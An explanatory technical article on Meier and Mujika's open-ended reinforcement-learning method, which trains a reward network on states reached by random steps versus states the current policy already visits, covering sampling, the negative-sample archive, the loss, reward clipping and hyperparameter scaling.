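# Training a reward network from positive and negative samples for reinforcement learning

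## What the method does and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a real one, and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. It gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the field, describes the reward as a signal that the agent perceives from the environment, but *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview, points out that the user has to define it.

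A reward is easy to specify for a video game because the game keeps a score, but a robot working at a desk has no score to use. Stanford's *Learning Rewards*, a lecture from CS 224R, gives the example of putting a pencil case behind a notebook. A child could judge whether the robot has succeeded, but writing that judgement as a formula is hard. The robot has a camera image made up of many thousands of pixel values, so someone must first build software that finds the pencil case and the notebook in it. They must then define "behind", including how far behind and from which side of the desk. They must also decide whether the task counts as done if the gripper is still holding the case, or if the robot left the case alone and dragged the notebook forward.

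If the designer settles all this and rewards the agent only for complete success, an agent that starts by moving its arm at random may go a very long time without a reward to learn from. Murphy discusses this problem as sparse reward. The natural remedy is to reward partial progress as well, such as touching the case, but the agent may then pursue those rewards instead of the task. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to repeatedly touch and release the ball instead of playing the game.

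A reward network is a neural network that maps an observation to a single number, which the agent receives as its reward. It replaces a hand-written reward formula. Ordinary supervised learning trains the network to score one set of observations high (positive samples) and another low (negative samples), so the learned reward depends on where the two sets come from. In *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions* (Meier and Mujika, 2022), the agent produces both sets. The negative samples are states that its current behaviour already reaches, and the positive samples are states that it reaches by acting randomly from there.

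### The terms

A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. An observation is what the agent receives of that state, and it may be incomplete. In the maze that Meier and Mujika use for their first experiments, the observation is a 32-by-32 grid of zeros with a single 1 at the agent's position, which fully describes the state. In their simulated robot experiments, the observation lists joint positions, angles and speeds but omits the robot's location on the floor. The reward network takes observations as input, so two states that look the same to the agent get the same reward. Writers in the field often say "state" when they strictly mean "observation", as OpenAI acknowledges, and the term "visited states" in this method is an example.

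At each step the agent takes an action. The maze allows five actions (moving in one of four directions or staying put), while a robot's action is a list of real numbers. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes, and in this method it is a neural network. The policies are stochastic, meaning that actions are drawn at random from a distribution the network sets. In the maze, the network outputs a probability for each action and the program draws one. For a robot, the network outputs an average action and the program draws one near it. An episode is one run from the starting position until the environment ends it or time runs out (after 250 steps in the maze).

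The return is what the agent tries to make large. It is the sum of the rewards from some moment t onwards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinking the later ones:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

In Murphy's worked example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. This gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. Stanford's *RL Basics* gives a rule of thumb that rewards matter out to about 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 100 steps at 0.99 and only 10 at 0.9. Meier and Mujika use 0.99 in the maze. Their method moves the reward further from the start as it runs, so the reward's discounted value at the start shrinks. At a distance of 200 steps, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.13 there.

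In general, a reward can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but the reward network takes only the current observation as input. It can therefore reward an agent for being in a certain state, but it can reward a movement only to the extent that a single observation shows it. This is a mild restriction for the robots, because their observations include speeds. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a notoriously difficult Atari game, Meier and Mujika make each observation a stack of the last four frames, which shows speed and direction.

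Training the policy takes a second network. The value network estimates, for any state, the return that the agent can expect if it carries on from there with its present policy. In actor-critic training the policy is the actor and the value network is the critic, a division on which, according to *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), many deep reinforcement-learning algorithms rest. After each step the program computes

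δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is the critic's estimate, s the state before the action and s′ the state after it. Say the critic put the old state at 0.5 and the new one at 0.6, and the step itself brought no reward. With γ at 0.99, δ is then 0.094. The step turned out a little better than the critic had predicted, so training makes that action a little more likely in that state, and nudges the critic's estimate of s upwards. A negative δ has the opposite effect. In this way the agent can learn from a step that paid nothing, provided that it led somewhere promising.

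Meier and Mujika use two versions of this scheme. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains the maze agent, uses δ almost unchanged as an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's usual choice. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains the robots and the Atari agent, reuses each batch of experience for several updates and removes the incentive to move any action's probability far from its value before those updates. Other algorithms would also work with a reward network, but actor-critic methods are attractive because the value network is separate from the policy, so what it has learned can carry over from one reward to the next.

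Entropy regularisation adds a small multiple of the policy's entropy to the training objective, which encourages the agent to stay somewhat unpredictable. The entropy in a given state, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is zero if the policy always picks the same action and greatest if it picks all actions equally often. Practitioners usually add this term to keep training smooth. In this method it also produces more varied negative samples, because a less predictable policy visits a wider range of states.

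### The loop

The process starts from a reward network that has not yet learned anything. One round then goes as follows.

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run that policy from the starting position and store the states it visits as negative samples.
3. From wherever it has got to, act at random for a fixed number of steps and store those states as positive samples.
4. Refit the reward network, so that it outputs a high number for the positive samples and a low one for the negative samples.
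5. Go back to step 1 with the new reward.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat many times to fill both sets before the refit. Meier and Mujika count the policy from a round, together with the reward it was trained on, as one skill.

A corridor example shows why this drives the agent outwards. The cells are numbered from 0, the agent starts in cell 0, and its first policy stays within cells 0 to 3. A short run of random steps from there mostly revisits those cells but occasionally reaches cell 6. Cells 4 to 6 appear only among the positive samples, so the refitted network scores them high. Cells 0 to 3 appear in both sets, but much more often among the negatives, so they score low. An agent trained on this reward has to walk to cells 4 to 6 to score well. Once it does so reliably, those cells supply the next round's negative samples, random steps from cell 6 reach cells 7 to 9, and the high reward moves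 to these new cells.

In the second round, random steps from cell 6 also lead back to cell 3. The new policy passes through cell 3 quickly, and in an environment less confined than a corridor it might not go there at all. If the refit used only the latest negative samples, the network could start rewarding previously visited areas again, and the agent might go back and forth indefinitely. Meier and Mujika therefore keep an archive of the negative samples from all rounds and include it in every refit.

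The random steps also keep each new task easy enough to learn. Meier and Mujika describe the positive samples as states that the current policy can almost reach. The agent cannot yet collect the new reward, but its old policy already ends close to it. If training began with a reward at the far end of the maze, the reward would be too sparse, because an agent wandering from the starting position would in practice never find it. About forty short extensions can bring the agent to the far end, though each round extends its reach only as far as random actions happen to carry it.

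"Outwards" can also refer to something other than distance. If a robot does not observe its own location, moving to a different patch of floor does not affect its reward, and the new states it can reach are postures and speeds it has not produced before. This is how a simulated robot can end up doing front-flips, as one did in Meier and Mujika's experiments, even though nothing in the procedure specifies gymnastics.

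The method depends on giving low scores to states the policy already visits and high scores to those reached randomly. If the labels were swapped, the policy would already be collecting the highest available reward, and further training could only teach it to stray less. In the corridor, cells 0 to 3 would give reward and cells 4 to 6 would not, so the agent would stay in the first four cells. The next round would then draw its samples from those same cells and reinforce the same pattern of rewards.

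### Where it comes from and what it is for

Robert Meier and Asier Mujika, of the computer science department at ETH Zürich, released their paper as a preprint in February 2022 and presented it later that year in the main track of NeurIPS. They objected that reinforcement learning uses enormous amounts of computation to learn one task, and that most of this effort is lost when the task changes, even in the same environment. Computer vision and language processing had overcome a similar problem by first training general models, with no particular task in mind, and then adapting them. The counterpart in reinforcement learning is unsupervised skill discovery, in which an agent learns many behaviours without being given a task, in the hope that some of them will be useful for later tasks.

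*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) had already trained simulated robots to walk and jump without a task reward. Its method, DIAYN, looks for skills different enough that a discriminator, a network trained to tell sets of samples apart, can identify which skill is running from the states it visits. Meier and Mujika object that the user must fix the number of skills in advance, and that when an observation has many dimensions, skills can be perfectly recognisable while differing in only a few of them. For example, a robot could hold one joint at a different angle for each skill and leave everything else unexplored. The loop avoids the first problem because every round adds a skill and there is no set number of rounds. Whether it avoids the second has to be tested by experiment.

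Neural networks had also supplied rewards before 2022, but in the earlier work that Meier and Mujika cite, the training signal came from people who labelled states or whole runs, or from an existing task reward that the network was meant to supplement. In their method, the labels come from the agent's history and require no human effort.

If the robot at the desk ran this loop, it might well learn to push the pencil case and notebook around in dozens of ways, but nothing in the procedure would favour the one arrangement its owner wanted. To measure how useful their skills are for a specific task, Meier and Mujika let the loop produce 50 of them, score each with the environment's hand-written reward, and report the best. They don't train on that reward, but they need it, or some other way of judging the skills, to pick the best one.

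Meier and Mujika's network differs from the reward models that developers fit to human preferences, although both are neural networks that output a reward. As Stanford's lecture explains, people compare two pieces of behaviour and say which is better, and the preference model learns to give the preferred one the higher score. Its score therefore estimates how much people would approve of the behaviour, while a high score from Meier and Mujika's network means only that the observation resembles places the agent has come across but not yet learned to reach.

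## Collecting the positive and negative samples

After each round trains a policy, the program pauses training to collect both sets of samples. In Meier and Mujika's method, each episode has two phases of fixed length. The program follows the policy for the first k steps and records every state as a negative sample. It then takes random actions for the next k′ steps and records every state as a positive sample. After many such episodes, it copies the negatives into the archive, uses the positives for one refit, and then discards the positives.

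A state's label depends only on the phase in which the agent saw it. The program does not check whether a positive sample is new, so it will label a state positive even if the policy passes through it in every episode. The settings therefore determine whether the positives contain anything new. A dash in the table means that Meier and Mujika give no figure for that setting.

| Setting | Maze | Simulated robots | *Montezuma's Revenge* |
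|---|---|---|---|
| Steps under the policy (k), negatives | 200 | 300 | – |
| Random steps (k′), positives | 50 | 40 | – |
| Parallel environments for sampling | – | 8,192 | – |
| Episode length in training | 250 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Negatives that enter the archive | all | 1% | all, but new ones overwrite old ones after round 15 |

For the robots, one pass through the schedule gives 8,192 × 300 = 2,457,600 negatives and 8,192 × 40 = 327,680 positives if no episode ends early. The archive stores 24,576 of the negatives, or about three from each run of 300 steps. Sampling takes about 2.8 million simulation steps per round. Training the policy takes 10 million steps per skill for the half-cheetah and the ant, the two simpler robots, and 20 million for the humanoid, so sampling adds noticeably to the total.

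The refit makes 300 updates on batches of 171 samples, for a total of 51,300 draws, or about 2% of the samples the program collects in the round. A much smaller collection might have worked as well, although Meier and Mujika do not report trying one.

### What counts as a random action

In the maze and in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent picks from a short list of actions, "random" means every action is equally likely. For the robots, Meier and Mujika keep the policy's average action and increase the standard deviation around it.

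In the maze, the random phase ignores what the policy has learned, whereas a robot in the random phase still follows its policy, but with much more random variation in its actions. For example, if the policy sets a knee joint to 0.6 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, the random phase keeps the same average but might raise the standard deviation to 0.4. A humanoid that has learned to run will tend to keep running, though less steadily, so the positive samples will mostly be variations on running. If the program drew the joint commands uniformly instead, the humanoid would probably fall within a few steps, and the next reward would favour falling. Meier and Mujika observed that consecutive robot skills differ slightly in direction and speed, as one would expect from such positive samples.

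The width of the spread matters as much as the number of random steps. With too little extra noise, the positives look like the negatives, and with too much, the robot falls anyway. The paper doesn't report the width, so anyone reproducing the robot results has to find it in the released code.

### How long each phase should last

Meier and Mujika say that the policy phase should ideally last until the policy reaches rewarding states. Suppose the policy in the earlier corridor example has learned to walk from cell 0 to cell 6, where it collects reward, but k is too small and the program switches to random actions after three steps. The negatives then cover cells 0 to 3, and the random steps start from cell 3 and sometimes reach cell 6. The refitted network again gives cells 4 to 6 a high score, so the next policy learns what the previous one could already do.

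Making k too large does less harm. An agent that reaches a rewarding area can usually stay there and keep collecting, so the extra steps add more negatives from the area whose score the refit has to lower. But the episode has to be long enough for both phases. In the maze, 200 policy steps and 50 random steps fill the 250-step episode. A fixed k also becomes too small as the rewards move farther from the start. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the most complex skills need several hundred steps to reach a rewarding state.

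The policy phase could instead end when the agent reaches its goal. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) includes pseudo-code for Go-Explore, an algorithm that sends the agent back to a place it has seen before and then explores from there. In the accompanying description, the agent starts exploring once it reaches its goal or runs out of time. Meier and Mujika's loop could switch to exploration when the reward network's output passes a threshold, with k as the time limit.

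The effect of k′ is easier to calculate. On an open grid with four moves and a "stay" action, all equally likely, the agent moves one cell with probability 4/5. Successive steps are independent and have no preferred direction, so the expected squared distance from the starting point grows by 4/5 at each step. After 50 steps,

root-mean-square distance = √(50 × 4/5) = √40 ≈ 6.3 cells,

which is about a fifth of the width of the 32-cell maze. The positives include every state along the way, not only the last, so a typical positive sample is nearer, at about 4.5 cells. Walls shorten these distances further.

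The distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, so lengthening the random phase is an inefficient way to reach further. The agent would need 200 random steps to double the distance and 1,280 to get 32 cells away, whereas a trained policy covers 32 cells of open floor in 32 steps. Running more rounds is more efficient. The route to the far corner of the maze takes at least 62 moves and at most the 250 steps of an episode, so Meier and Mujika's agent gained about 1.5 to 6 moves per round on average over its roughly 40 rounds.

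If k′ is too small, the positive and negative samples differ little. Five random steps take the agent about two cells away, and a stochastic policy may wander that far by itself. If k′ is too large, the agent is likely to fall or the episode to end before the phase is over. The maze has a "danger zone" where three of the five actions (moving up, moving down and staying put) end the episode and send the agent back to the start, so an agent acting at random has a 6.4% chance of lasting three steps there. If the program keeps sampling after the agent returns to the start, the remaining positives come from the most familiar part of the maze.

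Meier and Mujika report these lengths but no experiment that varies them. The closest evidence comes from UPSIDE, a related method published the year before in *Direct then Diffuse* (Kamienny, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2021). An UPSIDE policy also has a trained part followed by uniformly random steps. A discriminator learns to recognise each policy from the states in its random part. The method chains the trained parts into a tree, so that new skills start where older ones end.

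Kamienny and colleagues tested UPSIDE in a maze with a narrow bottleneck, divided into 100 regions. The learned skills reached about 86 regions with both parts at 10 steps and 87 with both at 20. The number fell to 77 at 30 steps, 60 at 40 and 52 at 50. In a U-shaped maze the drop was smaller, from 71 regions at 10 steps to 59 at 50. Because they changed both lengths together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the random part, and they attribute the drop to skills that were too long for narrow passages. The experiment does show that a sensible length depends on the size of the environment, so it is risky to reuse 50 or 40 steps in a new one.

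They also built a version with the tree but without the random part. It reached 38 regions of the bottleneck maze and 50 of the U-shaped maze, while UPSIDE reached 86 and 71. This is fairly good evidence that some random steps after each skill are useful, though UPSIDE uses them to help train a discriminator, not to directly supply the states that the next reward favours.

### The archive

The archive keeps the reward from returning to places visited in earlier rounds, which matters most where paths branch. Suppose the policy turns left at a T-junction in one round and right in the next. The latest negatives then cover the stem and the right arm. Random steps from just right of the junction sometimes enter the left arm, and the program labels those states positive. Only the archive contains negatives from the left arm to offset these positives.

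The archive protects less well as it grows, because the refit averages its error over all the samples in it. If every round adds the same number of samples, a place that the agent visited only in round 3 makes up about a third of the archive after that round but only a fiftieth after round 50. Starting each refit from the previous round's weights helps, because low scores from earlier rounds persist until new samples change them. Still, an old place that appears often among the positives could become rewarding again.

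The negatives also take up storage. Over the 50 rounds that Meier and Mujika ran for the robots, the full set would come to about 123 million observations, or 49 gigabytes if each observation consists of 100 four-byte numbers. Keeping 1% reduces this to about half a gigabyte. Little is lost for states that the policy visits all the time, since neighbouring states in a run are nearly identical, but rare states can be missed entirely. If only one of the 8,192 runs passes through an unusual posture, and stays in it for ten steps, a random 1% sample has roughly a one-in-ten chance of including any of those steps. If none are included, a later round may reward that posture as if it were new.

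### Two shortcuts for *Montezuma's Revenge*

A stack of four images at 84 by 84 pixels, a common frame size in Atari research, takes about 28 kilobytes, some 70 times as much memory as the robot observation above. The game also requires many more rounds, because an agent can learn hundreds of different skills without leaving the first room. Meier and Mujika therefore let new negatives overwrite old ones after the 15th round. If every round contributes the same number, by round 300 the archive holds only 5% of the negatives the agent has produced.

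This brings back some of the risk the archive is meant to prevent. The game's layout reduces that risk, because the later skills that Meier and Mujika illustrate all begin with the agent going to the bottom of the room and killing the skull that patrols there. Each new batch of negatives therefore covers that shared route again. A ledge off the route, which the agent visited only in round 20, has no such protection once its samples are gone. Meier and Mujika do not say whether the reward ever returned to a place like that.

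They also drop positive samples that earn almost no reward. This is one of several measures they use to save computation, and they say longer training in every round could replace them all. Their reasoning seems to be that an undertrained policy often fails to reach the rewarded area, so its random steps start from the wrong place and produce positives unrelated to the current skill. Those states earn almost nothing under the current reward network, so they are easy to remove. A policy with enough training would produce few of them.

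The filter could also remove useful samples. Random steps might take the corridor agent from cell 6 to cell 9, which the network has not been trained on, so its output there depends on how it generalises from the neighbouring cells. Cell 9 passes the filter if the network extends the high score of cells 4 to 6 outwards, but if the output is low, the program discards the kind of state that the random phase is supposed to find.

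Meier and Mujika do not test any of these choices in a controlled experiment. They compare levels of entropy regularisation and ways of passing knowledge from one policy to the next, but they do not run the loop without the archive, with a different share of stored negatives, or with and without the filter. The argument for the archive is convincing even without such a test. The 1% and the 15 rounds are best read as settings that worked within the available memory.

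### Exploring better than at random

Meier and Mujika list random exploration among the method's three main limitations, because it can make progress slow in complex parts of an environment. *Go-Explore* (2019) had already described a simple improvement. Its agent returns to a stored place and takes 100 random actions, but at each step it has a 95% chance of repeating its previous action, so it moves in long stretches. On the open grid described above, the same rule would carry an agent about 32 cells in 50 steps, five times as far as independent random actions. In the danger zone, an agent already moving sideways would survive its next step 97% of the time instead of 40%. The rule needs no extra training, though in a maze with many walls the agent would waste much of its time pushing against them.

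A trained policy can explore better than random actions. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on the same algorithm, trains a policy that takes a target place as an extra input. Each time the agent returned to a stored place, the program chose with equal probability between taking random actions and letting the policy pursue further targets. The comparison is fair because both options started from similar situations equally often. The policy found over four times as many new cells (groups of similar states) as random actions did in both *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, another hard Atari game, and its advantage grew during training.

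That experiment compares two ways of exploring after arrival, but does not measure how much the agent gains from exploring at all at that point. *First Go, then Post-Explore* (2022) points out that the original Go-Explore work never compared the same algorithm with and without this phase.

The result does not carry over directly to Meier and Mujika's loop, because each policy there is trained for a single reward and cannot take a new target. They suggest using earlier skills as exploration policies instead. This could work well for a robot, since a humanoid that runs for 300 steps and then switches to an old jumping skill might produce running jumps. It looks less promising in the maze. A skill from round 10, started at the place the agent reached in round 30, would probably walk back towards its old reward, and most of the resulting positives would then match states already in the archive.

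Kamienny and colleagues propose training the random part of each policy to cover as much of its surroundings as possible, but leave this to future work. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a technique that might do this. It draws a random vector, uses it to define an arbitrary reward over observations, and gives the vector to the policy as an extra input. Each new vector rewards different states, so the agent's behaviour varies between draws but remains purposeful within each. Using the technique here would mean training a second policy for exploration, in addition to the one that learns the skill.

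The random walks can also help decide where to explore next. In *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) run every existing skill to its end, take random walks from there, and find the endpoint farthest from its nearest neighbours. They then use the skill that led to it as a guide for the others. In a bottleneck maze, their method covered 86% of the regions, compared with 79% for UPSIDE, but the results varied widely between runs. The lead was clearer in other layouts, such as an S-shaped maze, where the figures were 89% and 70%. The two methods differ in more than the choice of skill, so the random walks may not account for all of the gain.

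Always continuing from the latest skill, as Meier and Mujika do, takes fewer steps. With 50 robot skills, sampling from all of them at the published settings would take 139 million steps per round instead of 2.8 million, unless the program ran far fewer walks from each. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can be wasteful when skills take many steps, and offer a more efficient variant for those cases.

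*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning with Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning* (Shabbar, 2024), a workshop paper on work in progress, is a direct follow-up to the loop. It proposes to make each new policy faster to learn by finding starting weights that adapt quickly to a new reward.

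## Fitting the reward network and choosing its target values

Once the program has collected its samples, it holds three sets of observations: the positive samples, the negative samples from the current policy, and the archive. Meier and Mujika turn them into a reward by ordinary regression. They choose a positive number a, set the target value to a for every positive sample and to −a for every negative one, and train the network to bring its outputs close to these targets. The loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as it can, has one term for each set:

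L = mean₋ (R + a)² + mean_all (R + a)² + mean₊ (R − a)²

R is the network's output for an observation, and the three means are taken over the current negatives, the archive and the positives. Because each term is an average, the size of a set does not affect its weight. After 50 rounds the robots' archive is nearly four times as large as the latest set of positives, but the two have equal weight in the loss. The negatives together have twice the weight of the positives because two of the three terms push R towards −a.

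### The best possible output

To see what reward this loss produces, suppose that the network could give every state its own value, independently of all the others. Write p₊ for the share of the positive samples that a given state makes up, p₋ for its share of the current negatives, and p_all for its share of the archive. The state then adds

p₋ (R + a)² + p_all (R + a)² + p₊ (R − a)²

to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives

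(p₋ + p_all)(R + a) + p₊ (R − a) = 0,

and solving for R gives the best output,

R* = a (p₊ − p₋ − p_all) / (p₊ + p₋ + p_all).

This is an average of the targets a and −a, weighted by how common the state is in each set. Mao, Li and colleagues (2016) had derived the two-set version in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*, for a network that distinguishes real images from generated ones.

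The reward is positive only where p₊ exceeds the sum of p₋ and p_all. A state equally common in all three sets gets a reward of −a/3, so under this loss a tie counts as evidence that the state is familiar.

Suppose that in the corridor from earlier, after several rounds, the recent policies have spent much of their time in cell 12, the current policy sometimes gets a little further, and only random steps have reached cell 17. The shares below are illustrative, and the rest of each set lies in other cells.

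| Cell | p₊ | p₋ | p_all | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.80a |
| 13 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.09a |
| 14 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.61a |
| 17 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | a |

The reward network's outputs rise with distance from the familiar part of the corridor. Cell 14 still gives more than half of the maximum reward although the policy already spends 5% of its steps there, so an agent that gets slightly further than before earns slightly more.

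Cell 17 gets the maximum value even though it holds only 5% of the positives. It would get the same value if it held one in a million, because when a cell has no negatives the formula reduces to *a* for any nonzero p₊. A single lucky random walk can therefore set the next task, which may be very hard to learn. In practice, this happens only if the refit draws the sample. For the robots, it draws only about one positive in twenty, so a posture that accounts for ten positives has only about a 40% chance of being drawn at least once.

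For a state that appears in none of the three sets, the formula becomes 0/0. The loss does not constrain the network's output there, so the output depends entirely on how the network generalises. A policy may later exploit a high value that no sample supports.

Meier and Mujika claim that their loss gives a positive reward to positive samples never seen before and lowers the reward of everything else. The formula supports the first claim, but the loss only tends to lower the other rewards, because old places make up a shrinking share of the archive as it grows. A cell that makes up 1% of the archive, 5% of the positives and none of the current negatives has a best output of about 0.67a, however low its reward was in the previous round.

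The pseudo-code also adds the current negatives to the archive before fitting, which the formula doesn't show. They therefore count twice, once in their own term and once as part of the archive. In the first round the archive is identical to the current negatives, so a state receives a reward only if it is more than twice as common among the positives as among the negatives. If every round adds the same number of samples, the total weight on the current negatives in round n is 1 + 1/n. This falls to 1.1 by round 10 and 1.02 by round 50, so the double counting mostly affects the early rounds.

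### Clipping and the incentive to stay alive

The program clips the network's output to the range 0 to a before the agent receives it as a reward. In the corridor, this changes the reward in cell 12 from −0.80a to 0 and leaves the other three cells at the values in the table.

Meier and Mujika clip the reward so that the agent looks for positive samples instead of settling for less negative states. Without clipping, an agent in cell 12 could gain 0.35a per step by moving to another old cell with an output of −0.45a. That move is easy to learn, and an agent that made it might never find the new cells further on. With clipping, both cells give zero reward, so the move gains nothing.

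Negative rewards also give the agent an incentive to end the episode. With γ at 0.99, standing in cell 12 for 250 steps at −0.80a per step would add up to about −74a in discounted reward. If the corridor had a trap that ended the episode, as the maze does in its danger zone, an agent that had not yet found the positive cells would do best to walk into it.

The upper limit matters less in theory, because the best output never exceeds a. But a real network can overshoot its targets on inputs between or beyond the samples, and the limit stops the agent from earning extra reward by seeking out those inputs.

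Clipping at zero gives every familiar state a reward of zero, so the agent has no signal about which way to go until it reaches a state with a positive reward. This is the sparse-reward problem again, and Meier and Mujika rely on knowledge from earlier policies to overcome it.

A reward that is never negative also biases the agent against ending the episode. When an episode ends, the agent stops collecting rewards, which is the same as receiving zero from then on. If every step gives a positive reward, the agent always loses reward by ending the episode. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) analysed this problem in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, for adversarial imitation learning, where a discriminator learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's and the agent is rewarded for resembling the expert. A common reward in this setting is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's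 estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. Since D lies between 0 and 1, this reward cannot be negative.

Their example has two ordinary states and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps under both policies, so a fully trained discriminator gives it a D of 1/2. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the second policy's, so its D is 2/3. The move back never occurs in the expert's data and gets almost no reward.

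With base-10 logarithms, the reward is then about 0.30 for the move from 1 to 2 and about 0.48 for the final move. With γ = 0.99, the return is about 0.77 for the expert's route and about 1.06 for the looping route. The agent therefore does better by looping than by copying the expert, even though the discriminator is working perfectly. The direct route would have the higher return only if the reward for the first move were less than about 2% of the reward for the final move.

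Another common reward, log D, has the opposite problem. It is never positive, so it penalises every step and the agent benefits from ending the episode early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects survival bias and termination bias, and proposes rewards that can be positive or negative. According to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), the 2020 paper's formula is log D − log(1 − D), which is zero when the discriminator outputs 0.5.

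Kostrikov and colleagues had already criticised that formula. Early in training, the discriminator can easily tell the agent from an expert, so nearly all the rewards are negative and agents often learn to end episodes early. The 2020 paper nevertheless reports successful imitation on tasks with one or several ways of ending an episode. Both findings can be true if agents in those tasks recover from the early bias, but a formula that can produce both positive and negative rewards does not guarantee a balance between them.

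Meier and Mujika's reward would have the same termination bias without clipping. It could range from −a to a, but most states that an untrained policy visits would be familiar and therefore have negative reward. Clipping replaces this bias with a survival bias, which probably suits their purposes better. A humanoid that must stay upright to keep collecting reward is more likely to learn a useful skill than one that gains from falling over, at least if a fall ends the episode. The survival bias is also weaker than in Kostrikov and colleagues' example, because looping among familiar states gives exactly zero reward.

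The bias is harmful when the new behaviour ends the episode. Suppose cell 17 were an exit, so the agent could collect the reward a there only once. With γ at 0.99, staying in cell 13 for 0.09a per step has a discounted return of about 9a, so the agent would stay there and never learn to leave. The loop is therefore poorly suited to finding skills that end the episode.

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by learning a reward for the state after an episode ends. They mark that state with an extra input and include it in the discriminator's training data, so that the discriminator can learn from the expert whether ending is desirable. Meier and Mujika's loop has no expert. Random actions probably end episodes more often than a trained policy does, so the "episode over" state would be common among the positives, and the next policy might learn to end episodes as quickly as possible. The archive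 would then fill with that state, which would correct the error, but at least one round would be wasted.

### What the size of a changes

In the ideal solution, doubling a doubles every output and both clipping limits, so the policy with the highest return stays the same. In practice, other parts of the training have fixed scales, so a determines how large the reward is relative to them.

One of these is the entropy bonus. In the maze, Meier and Mujika set a to 0.05 and the basic entropy coefficient to 0.005. A policy that picks each of the five actions with equal probability has an entropy of log 5, or about 1.6, so the bonus can reach 0.008 in each state, about a sixth of the largest reward. If a were 5 with the same coefficient, the bonus would be less than 0.2% of the largest reward, too little to keep the negative samples varied.

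The value network is also sensitive to a because it predicts returns. An agent that collects a at every step has a return of up to a/(1 − γ), which is 5 in the maze but would be 500 if a were 5. Errors in predicting such large returns produce large squared losses, so a learning rate that suits the maze's value of a may make training unstable when a is 5.

Meier and Mujika use 0.05 again for *Montezuma's Revenge* but 5 for the robots. The program then multiplies each reward by a factor that differs between robots, so they receive less than 5.

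| Robot | Multiplier | Largest reward per step | Discount factor γ | Largest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0.245 | 1.2 | 0.991 | 138 |
| Ant | 5.58 | 27.9 | 0.923 | 363 |
| Humanoid | 0.153 | 0.77 | 0.991 | 86 |

The same target value therefore produces a reward 36 times larger for the ant than for the humanoid. Meier and Mujika found the multipliers through an automatic search of 200 runs for each robot, looking for settings that made PPO good at running forwards under the hand-written reward. They reused those settings for the learned reward, which saved a separate search. However, the multipliers were tuned for a different reward, and reusing them gave the method some indirect help from the hand-written reward, which it otherwise doesn't use.

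Meier and Mujika may have chosen 5 to make the learned reward similar in size to the robots' hand-written rewards. The learned reward lies between 0 and 5, and the best skills earn roughly 1 to 9 per step under the hand-written rewards. Meier and Mujika do not explain the choice, and they report no experiment that varies a.

How much a matters also depends on the implementation of PPO. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* that PPO normalises its advantages, the estimates of how much better each action was than usual, before updating the policy. It still trains the value network on unnormalised returns. With this implementation, increasing a no longer weakens the entropy bonus, but it makes the value network's task harder.

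The size of a learned reward matters even more when the agent also receives a hand-written reward. Zhao and colleagues add a learned reward for natural movement to hand-written terms. They multiply the learned reward by 5 when their humanoid robot learns to walk and by 50 when it learns to get up after a fall, because the hand-written terms for getting up are larger, including one with a weight of 25. Meier and Mujika's loop has no hand-written reward, so there are fewer effects to balance when choosing a.

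### Network size and length of training

The reward network is small for the robots and larger for the environments with image-like observations. All three use a learning rate of 0.001.

| Setting | Maze | Simulated robots | *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target value a | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Reward network | Two convolutional and two fully connected layers | One hidden layer of 87 units | Convolutional network from earlier Atari research |
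| Updates per round | 500 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Samples per update | 3 × 256 = 768 | 3 × 57 = 171 | 3 × 243 = 729 |
| Total draws per round | 384,000 | 51,300 | 1,093,500 |

Each batch contains equal numbers of samples from the positives, the current negatives and the archive, which matches the equal weights of the three terms in the loss. If the program drew from all the samples together, positives would make up less of each batch as the archive grew, and the network could achieve a low loss by outputting −a almost everywhere.

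The value of a also affects how much of the fitting the network can complete. When a new state becomes thoroughly familiar, its best output moves from a towards −a, a distance of up to 2a. Meier and Mujika train the robots' reward network with Adam, which typically changes each weight by at most about the learning rate per update. The 87 hidden units use tanh, so their values lie between −1 and 1. Changes to the output layer alone can therefore shift the network's output by at most about 0.09 per update.

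With a at 5, the output would take more than 100 of the 300 updates to cover the full distance of 10, even if every hidden unit were at its limit and every change pushed the same way. Changes to the hidden layer can speed this up, but a refit may well end before the outputs reach their targets. With a at 0.05, the same network could cover the distance of 0.1 in two updates and might overshoot. The right number of updates therefore depends on a, so changing one is a reason to check the other.

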